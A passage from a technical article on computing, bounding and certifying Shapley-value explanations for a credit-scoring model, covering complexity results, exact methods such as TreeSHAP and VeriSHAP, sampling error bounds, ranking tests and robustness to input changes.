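| Sigmoid networks | None of the three | All three |

These are worst-case results about computing exact values for whole classes of models. A method could still be fast on the particular network a lender uses, and the results don't cover approximations. Vidal and Ferry point out that an NP-hard problem can be tractable in practice. They cite measurements in which solvers for mixed-integer programs, a standard family of hard optimization problems, became between a thousand and a million times faster from the early 2000s onwards.

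The results also don't imply that exact computation takes exponential time. Claims of that kind were commonly based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, needs exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false, with a version checked by computer in the proof language Lean. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) called the announcement that week's big news on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. The new algorithm also counts the solutions of 3-SAT formulas exactly in subexponential time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. It still doesn't run in polynomial time, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes, so P versus NP remains open and the table is still correct. The algorithm doesn't automatically speed up Shapley values, because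 translating a Shapley problem into such a formula can make it much larger. Even so, a certificate should not cite #P-hardness as proof that nobody could have computed the exact values.

### Exact methods for linear models and trees

In a linear model, a feature adds the same amount to every coalition, so its marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Without its interaction term, the credit model is 40I + 20D, and the applicant gets 20 points for income and 10 for debt. The baseline version uses the reference value instead of the average, which gives 40 and 20.

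The same argument covers additive models, which sum one curve per feature. Income's marginal Shapley value is the height of its curve at the applicant's income minus the curve's average height over the background data. This formula does not give conditional Shapley values when features are correlated, because knowing one feature changes the expected height of the other features' curves.

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and co-authors published in 2020, is the best-known exact method for trees. Such methods are possible because an input follows exactly one path from the root to a leaf, which stores the output. The value of a coalition is therefore a sum over leaves, and linearity lets software compute the Shapley values one leaf at a time.

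Take one leaf and one background row. Some features on the path to this leaf send the applicant the right way but not the background row; call their number a. Others do the reverse; call their number b. A mixed input reaches the leaf only if all a features come from the applicant and all b features from the background row. (If some feature sends both the wrong way, no mixture reaches the leaf and it contributes nothing.)

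In a random order, one of the *a* features completes the path if the other *a* − 1 come before it and all *b* features come after it. This happens in a fraction (*a* − 1)! *b*! / (*a* + *b*)! of orders, so the leaf adds that fraction of its output to the feature's Shapley value. Each of the *b* features breaks a complete path if all *a* features come before it and the other *b* − 1 come after it, so the leaf subtracts a fraction *a*! (*b* − 1)! / (*a* + *b*)! of its output from that feature's value.

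The credit model is a tree with four leaves, which hold 80, 40, 20 and 0. With the all-zeros reference as the background row, the leaf with 80 is reached only when both features come from the applicant, so it adds 40 to each feature's value. The leaf with 40, for high income and high debt, adds 20 to income and subtracts 20 from debt. The leaf with 20 adds 10 to debt and subtracts 10 from income. The totals are 50 for income and 30 for debt, which match the baseline values from the earlier comparison. Averaging over background rows gives marginal values, and summing these over trees gives the values for an ensemble. The amount of computation grows with the number of leaves and rows, not with the number of coalitions.

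The name TreeSHAP does not specify which values a program computed. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* describes it as a polynomial-time method for marginal values on a finite dataset. Van den Broeck and colleagues treat it as an attempt to compute conditional values. They give an example where the published algorithm gets these wrong and conclude that no correction could make it both exact and polynomial-time unless P = NP. The two descriptions are compatible because they concern different value functions. A certificate should specify "exact marginal values against these background rows", not just "TreeSHAP values".

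*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* extends the polynomial-time results for trees and linear models to background distributions given by hidden Markov models, which generate features one after another from an unobserved state. Independent features and finite datasets are special cases. The method converts the model, the distribution and the coalition weights into automata that read features in sequence and multiply matrices, and combines them into a single calculation. A lender could use it to replace a small background sample with a fitted distribution, but the values would then be exact only for that distribution, which someone would have to justify.

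The same paper also covers global values, which it defines as the average of the signed Shapley values. In the credit example, this average is 0 for every feature under the marginal version, because positive and negative values cancel. For a finite dataset and a tree model, explaining each row and averaging the absolute values still gives the exact aggregate SHAP values of 25 and 15.

Boetius and colleagues list several exact methods for neural networks with restricted architectures, including tensor networks and certain graph networks. An auditor who receives values from one of these methods has to establish which value function it uses and whether the deployed model has the required architecture.

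### Bounding many coalitions at once

Boetius and colleagues' own algorithm, VeriSHAP, accepts general networks. It adapts methods from neural network verification, where researchers prove statements about every input in a given range. VeriSHAP bounds a feature's contribution over large groups of coalitions instead of scoring them one by one.

The credit score can be written as a small network:

f = 40I + 20D + 20 · max(0, I + D − 1)

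The last term is 20 when both features are 1, and 0 otherwise, so the scores are the same as before. The max(0, ·) operation is a ReLU, a common building block of neural networks. Income's value against the all-zeros reference should be 50.

VeriSHAP groups the coalitions into branches. A branch consists of all coalitions that include certain features and exclude certain others, while the remaining features are undecided. VeriSHAP starts with one branch, in which every feature is undecided. In this example, that branch contains the four coalitions that can be formed from debt and postcode.

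VeriSHAP next bounds income's contribution over the whole branch. It represents each undecided feature by a variable d between 0 (the reference value) and 1 (the applicant's value), then uses bound propagation to calculate the range of outputs the network can produce. The simplest kind of bound propagation passes an interval from layer to layer. The score lies between 40 and 80 with income known and between 0 and 20 without it, so income contributes between 20 and 80 points.

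That range is wider than necessary, because its extremes combine low debt in one score with high debt in the other. Linear bound propagation avoids this by keeping each score as a formula in d. The score is 40 + 40d with income and 20d without it, so the contribution is 40 + 20d, which lies between 40 and 60. The Shapley value is an average of contributions, so it also lies between 40 and 60.

To narrow the range, VeriSHAP splits the branch on a feature, here debt. Income contributes exactly 60 in the branch that includes debt and exactly 40 in the branch that excludes it. Each branch has a weight of one half, so income's Shapley value is 30 + 20 = 50. Postcode is still undecided in both branches, but it does not affect the network's output, so the bounds already coincide and VeriSHAP can evaluate two branches instead of four coalitions.

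The weight of a branch with s decided features, r of them included, is

1 / ((s + 1) · C(s, r))

where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r features out of s. Boetius and colleagues derive this with an integral, but it also has a simple reading in terms of orders. Put income and the s decided features in a random order. The weight is the probability that the r included features all come before income and the excluded ones all come after. If VeriSHAP split the branch with debt again, on postcode, the new branches would have weights of 1/3 with postcode and 1/6 without it. They add up to the original one half.

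The algorithm computes a lower bound on the Shapley value by multiplying each branch's weight by its lowest possible contribution and adding up the results. The upper bound uses the highest possible contributions. The true value lies between the two at every stage, so a user can stop whenever the interval is narrow enough. Until then, the algorithm splits the branches that add most to the interval's width, which are those with the largest product of weight and gap between bounds. It stops splitting branches whose bounds already agree. In the worst case, it continues until every branch holds a single coalition, which takes exponentially many splits.

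With the marginal value function, VeriSHAP bounds the output for each background row and averages the bounds. The result is wider than necessary partly because the bounds also cover inputs partway between the applicant and the reference that no coalition produces. On three datasets small enough to check, however, Boetius and colleagues found that nearly all of the excess width came from the approximations in bound propagation.

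A linear model needs no splitting. Without the interaction term, income contributes 40 points to every coalition, and linear bound propagation computes this in the first branch. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so a branch needs no further splitting once all its inputs, with and without the feature, fall within the same linear piece.

However, the algorithm finishes immediately only when it bounds the contributions of one feature. To save work, the full version bounds the coalition scores v(S) and derives intervals for all features from them. For 40I + 20D, these scores range from 0 to 60 over all coalitions, so the first interval for income runs from −60 to 60. The algorithm therefore has to split even though the model is linear.

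### How far VeriSHAP gets

Boetius and colleagues ran the algorithm on a single graphics card with 48 GB of memory. In one experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they divided an image of a 2 into an 8 × 8 grid and explained the network's score for the digit 4, setting absent squares to zero. The 64 squares form about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ coalitions. The pattern of attributions was visible after 25 seconds, and the algorithm had computed the exact values after 34 seconds.

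According to Boetius and colleagues, the algorithm finished because the value function was constant across many coalitions. The zero reference probably contributes to this, since much of an MNIST image is already black and replacing a black square with zeros changes nothing. The network is also small, with two convolutional layers of 4 and 8 channels followed by layers of 392 and 64 neurons. The result therefore doesn't show that 64 features are manageable in general.

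The tests on tabular data are closer to the lender's problem. They used the marginal value function with 100 background rows and ten test inputs per dataset. The table gives median times for some datasets. "Within 10%" means that every Shapley value differs from the midpoint of its interval by at most 10 percent of the network's output. A dash means the method ran out of memory or exceeded ten minutes.

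| Dataset | Features | Neurons per hidden layer | Enumeration | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 8 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Credit card default | 23 | 64, 64, 64 | – | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Automobiles | 25 | 32, 32 | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 32, 32 | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Annealing | 38 | 32, 32 | – | 269 s | – | – |
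| Sonar | 60 | 32, 32 | – | 13 s | – | – |

Scoring every coalition was faster than VeriSHAP up to 20 features but ran out of memory beyond that. VeriSHAP computed exact values at 25 features (2²⁵ coalitions) and reached the 10 percent bounds at 60 features.

The algorithm could not reach even the 10 percent bounds on three datasets with fewer than 60 features, namely hepatitis C (28), lung cancer (56) and online news (58). The lung cancer network has two layers of only 4 neurons, far fewer than the sonar network, so network size doesn't explain the failures. The width of the first interval relative to the output is a better predictor. It correlated strongly (0.96 on logarithmic scales) with the number of branches needed to reach the 10 percent bounds, so a user can find out early whether a run is likely to succeed.

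Boetius and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of 1 to 32,768 neurons on an easy task, classifying mushrooms as edible or poisonous. The running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. They suggest that the networks learned similar decision boundaries, so the larger ones did not need many more splits. With 8 hidden neurons, computing exact values took 25 seconds for a ReLU network but 670 seconds for a tanh network, which has no linear pieces.

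The 10 percent bounds can be too wide for a lender to prove which feature mattered more. For the credit applicant with a score of 80, intervals centred on the true Shapley values would run from 19.5 to 35.5 for income and from 9.5 to 25.5 for debt. These overlap, so they don't prove that income mattered more. Bounds of 1 percent would separate them. Intervals prove a ranking when one feature's lower bound is above the other's upper bound, even if neither value has been computed exactly.

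Sampling methods such as KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP take much less time per run than VeriSHAP, but Boetius and colleagues found that these methods could not match its accuracy with the same amount of memory. The researchers also used VeriSHAP's exact values to measure the sampling methods' errors on networks too large for enumeration.

A VeriSHAP certificate covers one input, one network and one value function with its chosen background sample. At 133 seconds each, explaining 1,000 declined credit card applicants exactly would take about 37 hours on the same hardware, and the lender would have to repeat this after retraining the network or changing the background rows. The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but graphics cards round their results, so an auditor who needs a strict guarantee would need to know how the software accounts for rounding. Exact marginal values for a sum of trees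 take polynomial time to compute for every applicant, which might be a reason to choose such a model if the lender knows in advance that it will have to certify its explanations.

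## Bounding the sampling error of values and rankings

For models that are neither trees nor small networks, SHAP software usually estimates the values from a sample of coalitions, so two runs can give different values for the same model and input. Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023), in *Shaping Up SHAP*, ran KernelSHAP three times on one record with identical settings, asking for four features each time, and got three lists that did not match. A certificate for such estimates has to bound their distance from the exact values and state the probability that the bound fails. The model, input and background distribution are fixed here, so the bound does not cover differences between trained models.

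### Permutation sampling

The simplest estimator follows the definition of the Shapley value. For the marginal value function, the software draws a random order of the features and a random row of background data. It then switches the row's features to the applicant's values one at a time, in that order, and records each change in the score as that feature's contribution. A feature's expected contribution is its Shapley value, so its average contribution over m such passes is an unbiased estimate.

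Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average can stray from its expectation. If every contribution lies in an interval of width R, the average of m independent contributions misses by e or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2me²/R²). The probability that at least one of n features misses is at most the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound), which is 2n·exp(−2me²/R²). Requiring this to be no more than d and solving for m gives

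m ≥ R²/(2e²) · ln(2n/d)

Suppose a lender's model has 20 features and its scores run from 0 to 80. A single switch can move the score by anything from −80 to +80, so R = 160. To get all 20 values within one point (e = 1) with a failure probability of 5 percent (d = 0.05), the lender needs 12,800 · ln(800), or about 85,600 passes. Each pass scores 21 inputs, so explaining one applicant's score takes about 1.8 million model calls.

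Halving the error tolerance e quadruples the number of passes, while cutting the failure probability d from 5 percent to 0.05 percent increases it by only 69 percent. The bound's only assumption about the model is the range of its scores, and an auditor can check every number in the bound.

### Shorter intervals from the variance

Hoeffding's inequality allows for contributions that jump between −80 and +80, but few features' contributions vary that much. If a feature's contributions have a standard deviation s of 10, their average becomes accurate in far fewer passes. After m passes, the central limit theorem gives the usual interval, the estimate plus or minus z·s/√m, where z = 3.02 keeps the overall chance of error across 20 features to about 5 percent. An interval of ±1 then takes about 910 passes.

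This interval is asymptotic, meaning that its error rate only approaches 5 percent as m grows. It can fail, for example, on a model with 100 features that outputs 80 if all are present and 0 otherwise. In each order, the last feature contributes 80 and the others contribute nothing, so every Shapley value is 0.8. After 100 passes, about 37 of the features will never have come last. For these, the software reports a value of 0 with a standard error of 0, wrongly indicating that the estimate is exact.

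The empirical Bernstein inequality is a compromise. It uses the observed standard deviation but holds at any sample size, because it adds a term for rare large contributions. The error is at most √(2s²L/m) + 3RL/m, where L = ln(3n/d). The lender's 20-feature model would need the following numbers of passes for an error of one point, if s turns out to be 10 for every feature:

| Bound | Passes | Valid for |
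|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 85,600 | Any sample size |
| Empirical Bernstein | 6,400 | Any sample size |
| Normal interval | 910 | Large samples, approximately |

In *Shapley Values*, Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove that the estimates from both permutation sampling and KernelSHAP become normally distributed as the sample grows. They checked their formula for KernelSHAP on a game with four features, and the predicted standard deviations matched those of 1,000 repeated runs with as few as 256 sampled coalitions per run. However, that game has only 14 coalitions besides the empty and the full one, so even the smallest sample drew each about 18 times on average. With 20 features there are about a million coalitions, and a typical sample misses nearly all of them.

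*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies this more realistic case and shows that the usual large-sample formula for the mean squared error is already accurate when the number of sampled coalitions is about n times a power of log n. This supports using the standard error as a measure of typical error, but it doesn't guarantee that an interval has its stated coverage.

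Some software also uses the standard error to decide when to stop sampling. The algorithm in Covert and Lee's *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) updates its standard errors after every draw and stops once the largest is below a chosen fraction of the gap between the highest and lowest values. For the credit applicant with values of 27.5, 17.5 and 0, a fraction of 1 percent means the algorithm stops once the largest standard error is below 0.275. The rule is sensible, but a run can stop too early because its estimated standard errors happen to be too small.

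### Error from the background rows

Even when Shapley values are computed exactly, they vary with the background sample, so using only some of the rows adds error. By linearity, a marginal Shapley value is the average of the baseline Shapley values against each row. In the credit model f = 40I + 20D + 20ID, the applicant's income is worth 0 against a row with high income, 50 against a row with low income and high debt, and 60 against a row with low income and low debt. Across the background rows, these values average 27.5, with a standard deviation of 27.7.

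With 100 randomly drawn rows, the standard error is therefore about 2.8 points, and scoring more coalitions doesn't reduce it. Permutation sampling draws a new row for each pass, so its intervals already include the variation between rows. In this example, the rows account for 97 percent of the variance in income's contributions, and the order of the features accounts for 3 percent.

The lender needs about 3,000 rows to certify income's value to within ±1 for the whole distribution, not just the sampled rows, even if the calculation for each row is exact.

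### KernelSHAP as a regression

In permutation sampling, each score helps to estimate at most two features' values. KernelSHAP uses every scored coalition for all features at once by fitting an additive approximation to the game. Each feature gets a number x(i), and the predicted score of a coalition is v(none) plus the numbers of its members. The fit minimizes

Σ k(S) · [v(S) − v(none) − Σ x(i)]², with k(S) = 1 / (C(n, s) · s · (n − s))

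where the outer sum runs over all coalitions except the empty and full ones, the inner sum runs over the members of S, and s is the size of S. All n numbers must add up to v(N) − v(none). Charnes and co-authors proved in 1988 that the solution is exactly the Shapley values.

The credit model without postcode gives the simplest example. Income alone raises the average score by 25 and debt alone raises it by 15, but their Shapley values must add up to 45. Both coalitions have the same weight, so the best fit splits the remaining 5 points equally, giving 27.5 for income and 17.5 for debt.

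The general proof compares two features, i and j. At the best fit, shifting a little credit from j to i cannot improve the fit. Such a shift only affects the fit on coalitions that contain exactly one of the two. Setting its effect to zero shows that x(i) − x(j) is a weighted average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) over all coalitions S that contain neither. The weights are s!(n − s − 2)!/(n − 1)!. Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the one for i gives the same weighted average. The two solutions therefore agree on every difference between features, and since they also have the same total, they agree on every value.

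KernelSHAP draws coalitions with probability proportional to k(S) and solves the regression using only those coalitions. Mayer and Wüthrich point out that the result is not strictly unbiased, because there is always some chance that the sampled coalitions don't determine a unique solution. The SHAP library refines the sampling by including all coalitions of a given size if the budget allows, and by pairing each sampled coalition with its complement, the coalition of all the other features.

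*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why pairing helps. Any game is the sum of an even part, which gives a coalition and its complement the same score, and an odd part, which gives them opposite scores. The even part has no effect on Shapley values, because if adding feature i raises it by some amount in one ordering of the features, adding i lowers it by the same amount in the reverse ordering, and the two contributions cancel. In the regression, pairing separates the two parts, so the even part no longer adds noise to the estimates.

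Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing makes the estimates exact if features interact at most two at a time. For permutation sampling, one order and its reverse are enough. The credit model, whose only interaction is between income and debt, meets this condition. But an auditor usually cannot assume that a real model has no three-way interactions.

Kelodjou and colleagues propose removing the randomness instead. With 15 features, 30 coalitions contain either one feature or all but one, and 210 contain either two features or all but two. Scoring all 240 gives identical results on every run. The estimate can still be wrong, but its error is the same each time, so comparing runs cannot reveal it.

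### Leverage SHAP

KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities are a heuristic. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, replace them with leverage scores, a standard measure of how much a single observation can influence a regression. Computing leverage scores normally requires the whole regression table, which here has a row for almost every coalition, but Musco and Witter found a formula that avoids this.

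Subtracting the average from each row removes the constraint on the total, so a coalition of size s is represented by a list of ones and zeros minus s/n. The squared length of this list is s(n − s)/n. Because the weights k(S) treat all features alike, the leverage score is n times k(S) times the squared length, which simplifies to 1/C(n, s). There are C(n, s) coalitions of size s, so every size has a total leverage of 1. The software can therefore pick a size from 1 to n − 1 uniformly at random and then a random coalition of that size. With 20 features, coalitions of size 1 or 19 make up about 11 percent of the draws, compared with 30 percent under KernelSHAP's probabilities.

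Musco and Witter's theorem concerns how well the estimated values fit the game. Even the true Shapley values leave some misfit unless the game is additive. With probability at least 1 − d, Leverage SHAP returns values whose misfit is at most 1 + ε times this minimum, after an expected number of evaluations of order

n · log(n/d) + n/(ε·d)

For 20 features, ε = 0.1 and d = 0.05, this comes to about 4,100, out of a million coalitions. But the theorem leaves out a constant factor, so the lender cannot use 4,100 as a sample size. Lowering the failure probability also increases the required sample size much faster than under Hoeffding's inequality, since dividing d by 100 multiplies the second term by 100.

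The guarantee on the fit also bounds the error in the values, which is what a lender wants to know. The sum of the squared errors in the values equals n times the excess misfit, so it is at most n · ε times the minimum misfit. Stronger interactions raise the minimum misfit and so weaken the guarantee. In the two-feature credit game, the minimum misfit is 6.25. With ε = 0.1, the squared errors add up to at most 1.25, and neither value can be off by more than about 1.1 points. Without the interaction term, the minimum misfit is 0, so the same guarantee makes the values exact.

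Musco and Witter measure this with γ, the ratio of the misfit to the part of the game that the additive approximation explains. On four datasets with 4 to 12 features, the median γ ranged from 0.14 to 0.40. In games constructed to have a higher γ, the errors of all three regression methods they tested grew, so γ affects the actual errors and not only the proven bound. But calculating γ requires the scores of all coalitions, which are enough to compute the exact Shapley values.

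The guarantee does not bound relative error, because a method that estimated every value within a factor of two would have to distinguish zero from nonzero values. In a game where at most one coalition has a nonzero score, this requires finding that coalition, which is NP-hard even when the game's formula is available.

In experiments with tree models, whose exact values are available for comparison, Leverage SHAP had on average half the squared error of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP, excluding cases where the budget covered every coalition. Halving the squared error makes the errors themselves about 29 percent smaller. Depending on the dataset and the budget, Leverage SHAP's squared error was between 5 and 75 percent of KernelSHAP's.

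Pairing often reduced the error more than leverage scores did. On the Communities dataset with ten evaluations per feature, plain KernelSHAP had a relative squared error of 0.118. Pairing reduced this to 0.026, and Leverage SHAP, which also uses pairing, reached 0.014.

The published code differs slightly from the algorithm in the theorem because it fixes the number of coalitions of each size instead of drawing that number at random. Musco and Witter believe that the guarantee still holds but have not proved it. A lender whose certificate cites the theorem therefore has to state which version it ran.

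### Finite-sample bounds since 2025

KernelSHAP had been in use for eight years before anyone proved a finite-sample guarantee for it. In *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025) rewrote KernelSHAP's constrained regression as an unconstrained one, which let them apply standard results on random sampling from large matrices. Their theorem bounds the error in the values directly. In the worst case, KernelSHAP needs only about log n times as many evaluations as leverage sampling, and for some games it needs far fewer. In their tests on tree models, leverage sampling was more accurate.

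There are two obstacles to using this theorem in a certificate. First, it assumes independent draws, with or without replacement, but the SHAP library also pairs coalitions, a refinement that Chen and colleagues study only by experiment. Second, the required sample size depends on the misfit, which the user doesn't know. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that users cannot calculate their bounds.

Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, give a bound that a user can calculate. It applies to an estimator that averages weighted coalition scores instead of solving a regression. Earlier proofs bounded each feature's error separately and combined them with the union bound, which costs a factor of log n. Li and colleagues bound the whole list of errors at once. If every v(S) lies between −C and C, then

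(4nD·C²/e²) · ln(2/d)

evaluations are enough to keep the total error (the square root of the sum of squared errors) below e with probability 1 − d. For Shapley values, D depends only on n and stays below π².

For the lender's 20-feature model, D is about 6.2. Subtracting 40 from every score doesn't change the Shapley values and allows C = 40. With the baseline value function, where each evaluation is one model call, keeping the total error within one point takes about 2.9 million calls. Permutation sampling with Hoeffding's inequality would need about 36 million for the same guarantee, because each of the 20 errors would have to stay below 1/√20. If the lender only needs each value to be within one point, permutation sampling is the better choice because it needs only 1.8 million calls.

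Adalina itself also re-centres the scores on their running average, which reduces the mean squared error, but the constant in its guarantee is nine times larger. In Li and colleagues' own experiments, another weighted average, unbiased KernelSHAP, was sometimes considerably more accurate for Shapley values. They also found that pairing coalitions with their complements can make weighted averages less accurate when the two tend to have scores of opposite sign.

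The most accurate estimators have less usable bounds than some less accurate ones. Chen and colleagues found that regressions generally did better than weighted averages. Fumagalli and colleagues developed OddSHAP, a regression that includes selected interactions but fits only the odd part of the game. In their comparison of 11 methods on eight games, with about 100 evaluations per feature, OddSHAP had the best average rank. On a crime dataset with 101 features, its mean squared error was 0.13, against 0.75 for Leverage SHAP and 2.7 for permutation sampling. They proved that its estimates converge to the Shapley values as the budget approaches all 2ⁿ coalitions, but this doesn't give the lender an error bound at a budget of 10,000.

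Regression adjustment may be the best way to get accurate estimates whose error can be checked. Witter and co-authors' *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) fits a simpler model, such as a set of trees, to some of the scored coalitions and computes that model's Shapley values exactly. It then uses other coalitions to estimate and correct the difference between these values and the true ones, so the result is unbiased even if the simpler model is poor. Liu and colleagues show that if the simpler model is fixed beforehand, the remaining error is an average of independent terms. The lender can then use the variance-based intervals above, which get shorter as the simpler model improves.

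### Certifying a ranking

People often care more about which features rank highest than about their exact Shapley values. Error bounds that cover all features at once also establish the order of any two features whose intervals don't overlap. However, significance tests can often certify a ranking with fewer samples.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether the feature with the highest estimate really has the highest value. The highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be too high, so the test computes the probability of such a large lead given that this feature came first. When the runner-up is the closest challenger, the gap between the two estimates, divided by its standard error, must exceed the usual two-sided threshold (1.96 for an error rate of 5 percent), which doesn't rise with the number of features.

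They build two procedures from this test. The first certifies the order of the top features by testing first place against all lower ranks, then second place, and so on until a test fails. The ranks above that point are certified. The second certifies a set of K features as the top K, with K chosen in advance, by testing each member against every feature outside the set.

Suppose the credit applicant's estimates are 27.5 for income, 17.5 for debt and 0 for postcode, each with a standard error of 4. The gap between income and debt is 10, with a standard error of 5.7, which gives a ratio of 1.77. This is below 1.96, so the lender cannot certify at 5 percent that income mattered most. The ratio for debt and postcode is 3.1, and the ratio for income and postcode is larger, so the lender can certify that income and debt are the top two, but not their order. With standard errors of 2, it could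 certify the full ranking.

The procedures assume that the estimates are independent, unbiased and normally distributed, with known variances. Permutation-style sampling comes close to meeting these assumptions if it draws separate coalitions for each feature. KernelSHAP's estimates are not independent, because they must add up to a fixed total. If one is too high, the others must be too low on balance, which makes the gaps between estimates more variable than the test assumes. With 20 features and equal variances, the variance of a gap is only about 5 percent higher on average, but with two features it is twice as high.

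Goldwasser and Hooker tested both procedures on neural networks for five datasets with 12 to 30 features. For each dataset, they explained 30 inputs 50 times each and counted how often a procedure certified an incorrect result. The error rate stayed within the chosen level for every input. They treated the most common ranking across runs as the true one, which is reasonable but may be wrong. On networks of this size, VeriSHAP's exact values could now replace that ranking as the reference.

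The tests also showed that the procedure can often certify little. On the German credit data, it could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs at a 5 percent error rate. That rate applies to each explanation separately, so a lender that certifies 1,000 rankings can expect up to 50 to be wrong.

Adding samples to a failed test until it succeeds invalidates the stated error rate, because each new check could produce a false lead by chance. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two alternatives. SPRT-SHAP uses a sequential test that allows for repeated checks but requires stronger evidence. It rarely certified the order of the top five features for all inputs within its budget, although it could certify which features were in the top five. StableSHAP discards the data for the two features it could not separate and draws a new, larger sample for them.

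StableSHAP certified more, and its error rates stayed within the chosen level in the experiments, but the argument for it does not account for errors accumulating over rounds. New data makes each test valid only on its own. If two values are almost equal and the level is 10 percent, each round has about a 5 percent chance of certifying the wrong order, so the total risk after three rounds is close to 14 percent. An auditor could limit this risk by setting a maximum number of rounds in advance and dividing the error rate among them.

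Near-ties are also where sampling gets expensive. StableSHAP's estimate of the samples needed per feature is

(z/gap)² · (s₁² + s₂²)

where z is the threshold and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two features' contributions. If both are 10 and the error rate is 5 percent, a gap of 10 points takes about 8 samples, a gap of 1 point takes about 770, and a gap of 0.1 takes about 77,000. When the budget runs out, the algorithm returns its estimates with the message "Failed to verify".

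This result doesn't mean that the two values are equal, and more computing power may not change it. Under the conditional value function, income and postcode both have a value of exactly 13.3 for the credit applicant, so there is no correct order to find. The lender can still certify that the values are close. If the estimates are 0.1 points apart and each is within one point of its true value, the true values differ by at most 2.1 points.

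## Bounding the effect of small input changes

A certified ranking applies only to the exact input it was computed for. If an applicant reported an income of €35,000 and the correct figure is €35,200, the lender might want to know whether the explanation still holds. An explanation is robust to input changes if a small change in the input causes only a small change in the Shapley values, with the model, value function and background rows held fixed. A certificate of robustness has to give numerical limits for both the change in the input and the change in the Shapley values.

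### A bound from the Lipschitz constant

The simplest certificate uses the model's Lipschitz constant L, which bounds how much the output can change between two inputs: at most L times the distance between them. This distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes in the features. The distance depends on the features' units, so we assume the lender has divided each feature by its standard deviation.

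The baseline and marginal value functions fill in the unknown features with reference or background values, which stay the same when the applicant's input moves by a distance t. Each combined input therefore moves by at most t, and its score changes by at most L·t. Since v(S) is an average of such scores, it also changes by at most L·t.

A feature's contribution is the difference between two coalition scores, so it changes by at most 2L·t. The Shapley value averages these contributions, so it also changes by at most 2L·t.

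If L = 5 and the input moves by t = 0.1, each Shapley value changes by at most 2L·t = 1 point. The gap between two Shapley values also changes by at most 1 point, because it is a weighted average of the differences v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}), as in the KernelSHAP proof, and each difference changes by at most 2L·t. Two features more than 1 point apart therefore keep their order.

If only one feature changes, each Shapley value changes by at most L·t. Another feature's contribution can change only in the half of the orders where the changed feature comes before it. For the changed feature, only one of the two scores in each contribution can change.

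To test this on the credit model 40I + 20D + 20ID, let income and debt range from 0 to 1. The model is steepest when both are 1, where L = √(60² + 40²), or about 72. Lowering the applicant's income from 1 to 0.9 reduces income's baseline value from 50 to 45 and debt's from 30 to 29. The single-feature bound allows each value to change by up to 7.2 points, and the general bound allows up to 14.4.

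The Lipschitz constant has to hold for the combined inputs as well as for inputs near the applicant, because Shapley values depend on the network's outputs for both. A network can be almost flat around every real applicant but steep around unusual combinations of features.

### How the bound depends on the method

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) prove a general version of this result in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. If the input moves by t, the distance between the old and new lists of attributions is at most g·h·t, where g depends on the value function and h on the rule that turns coalition scores into attributions.

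| Choice | Factor |
|---|---|
| Baseline or marginal value function | g = L |
| Conditional value function | g = L + 2BM |
| Shapley value, Banzhaf value or leave-one-out | h = 2√n |
| Average score when the feature is known | h = √n |

The Banzhaf value weights every coalition equally, and leave-one-out removes one feature from the full input. For Shapley values, h is 2√n because if each of the n values changes by at most 2L·t, the vector of values moves by a Euclidean distance of at most 2√n·L·t. With 20 features, L = 5 and a shift of t = 0.1, this bound is about 4.5 points.

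Lin and colleagues show that h is 2√n for every linear rule that keeps each attribution between the feature's smallest and largest contributions. A lender therefore cannot get a much better guarantee of this type by replacing the Shapley formula with another such rule. The last rule in the table has a smaller factor because it never subtracts the score without the feature, but it can give credit to a feature that does nothing.

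The conditional value function needs an extra assumption because it fills in the unknown features from people who resemble the applicant, and this comparison group changes when the applicant's input changes. If a postcode boundary separates rich and poor areas, crossing it can change v(postcode) abruptly, even if the model never uses postcodes.

In the conditional bound, B is the largest absolute output of the model, and M limits how fast, in total variation distance, the distribution of the unknown features can change with the known ones. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. M is 0 for independent features, but for some data no finite M exists.

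For normally distributed features, Lin and colleagues give a formula for M based on the covariance matrix. With two standardized features and a positive correlation r, M is ½√(2r/(1 − r²)), which is about 1.05 for r = 0.8. If the lender's scores run from 0 to 80, subtracting 40 from each score allows B = 40, so g rises from 5 to about 89. The bound on the change in each value from the same shift of 0.1 then rises from 1 point to about 18.

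Lin and colleagues tested their theorem on a logistic regression with four features, two of them perfectly correlated. They moved 50 test inputs in random directions by up to 2 and recorded the largest change in the Shapley values at each distance. No change exceeded the theoretical bound. The changes were largest for conditional Shapley values, for which the bound was infinite.

Even the finite bounds were loose. With the coefficients that generated the data, L is about 1.5, so the bound on the four values together is about 6 times the distance. But Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the four together can never change by more than 4. This makes the bound useless beyond a distance of about 0.7.

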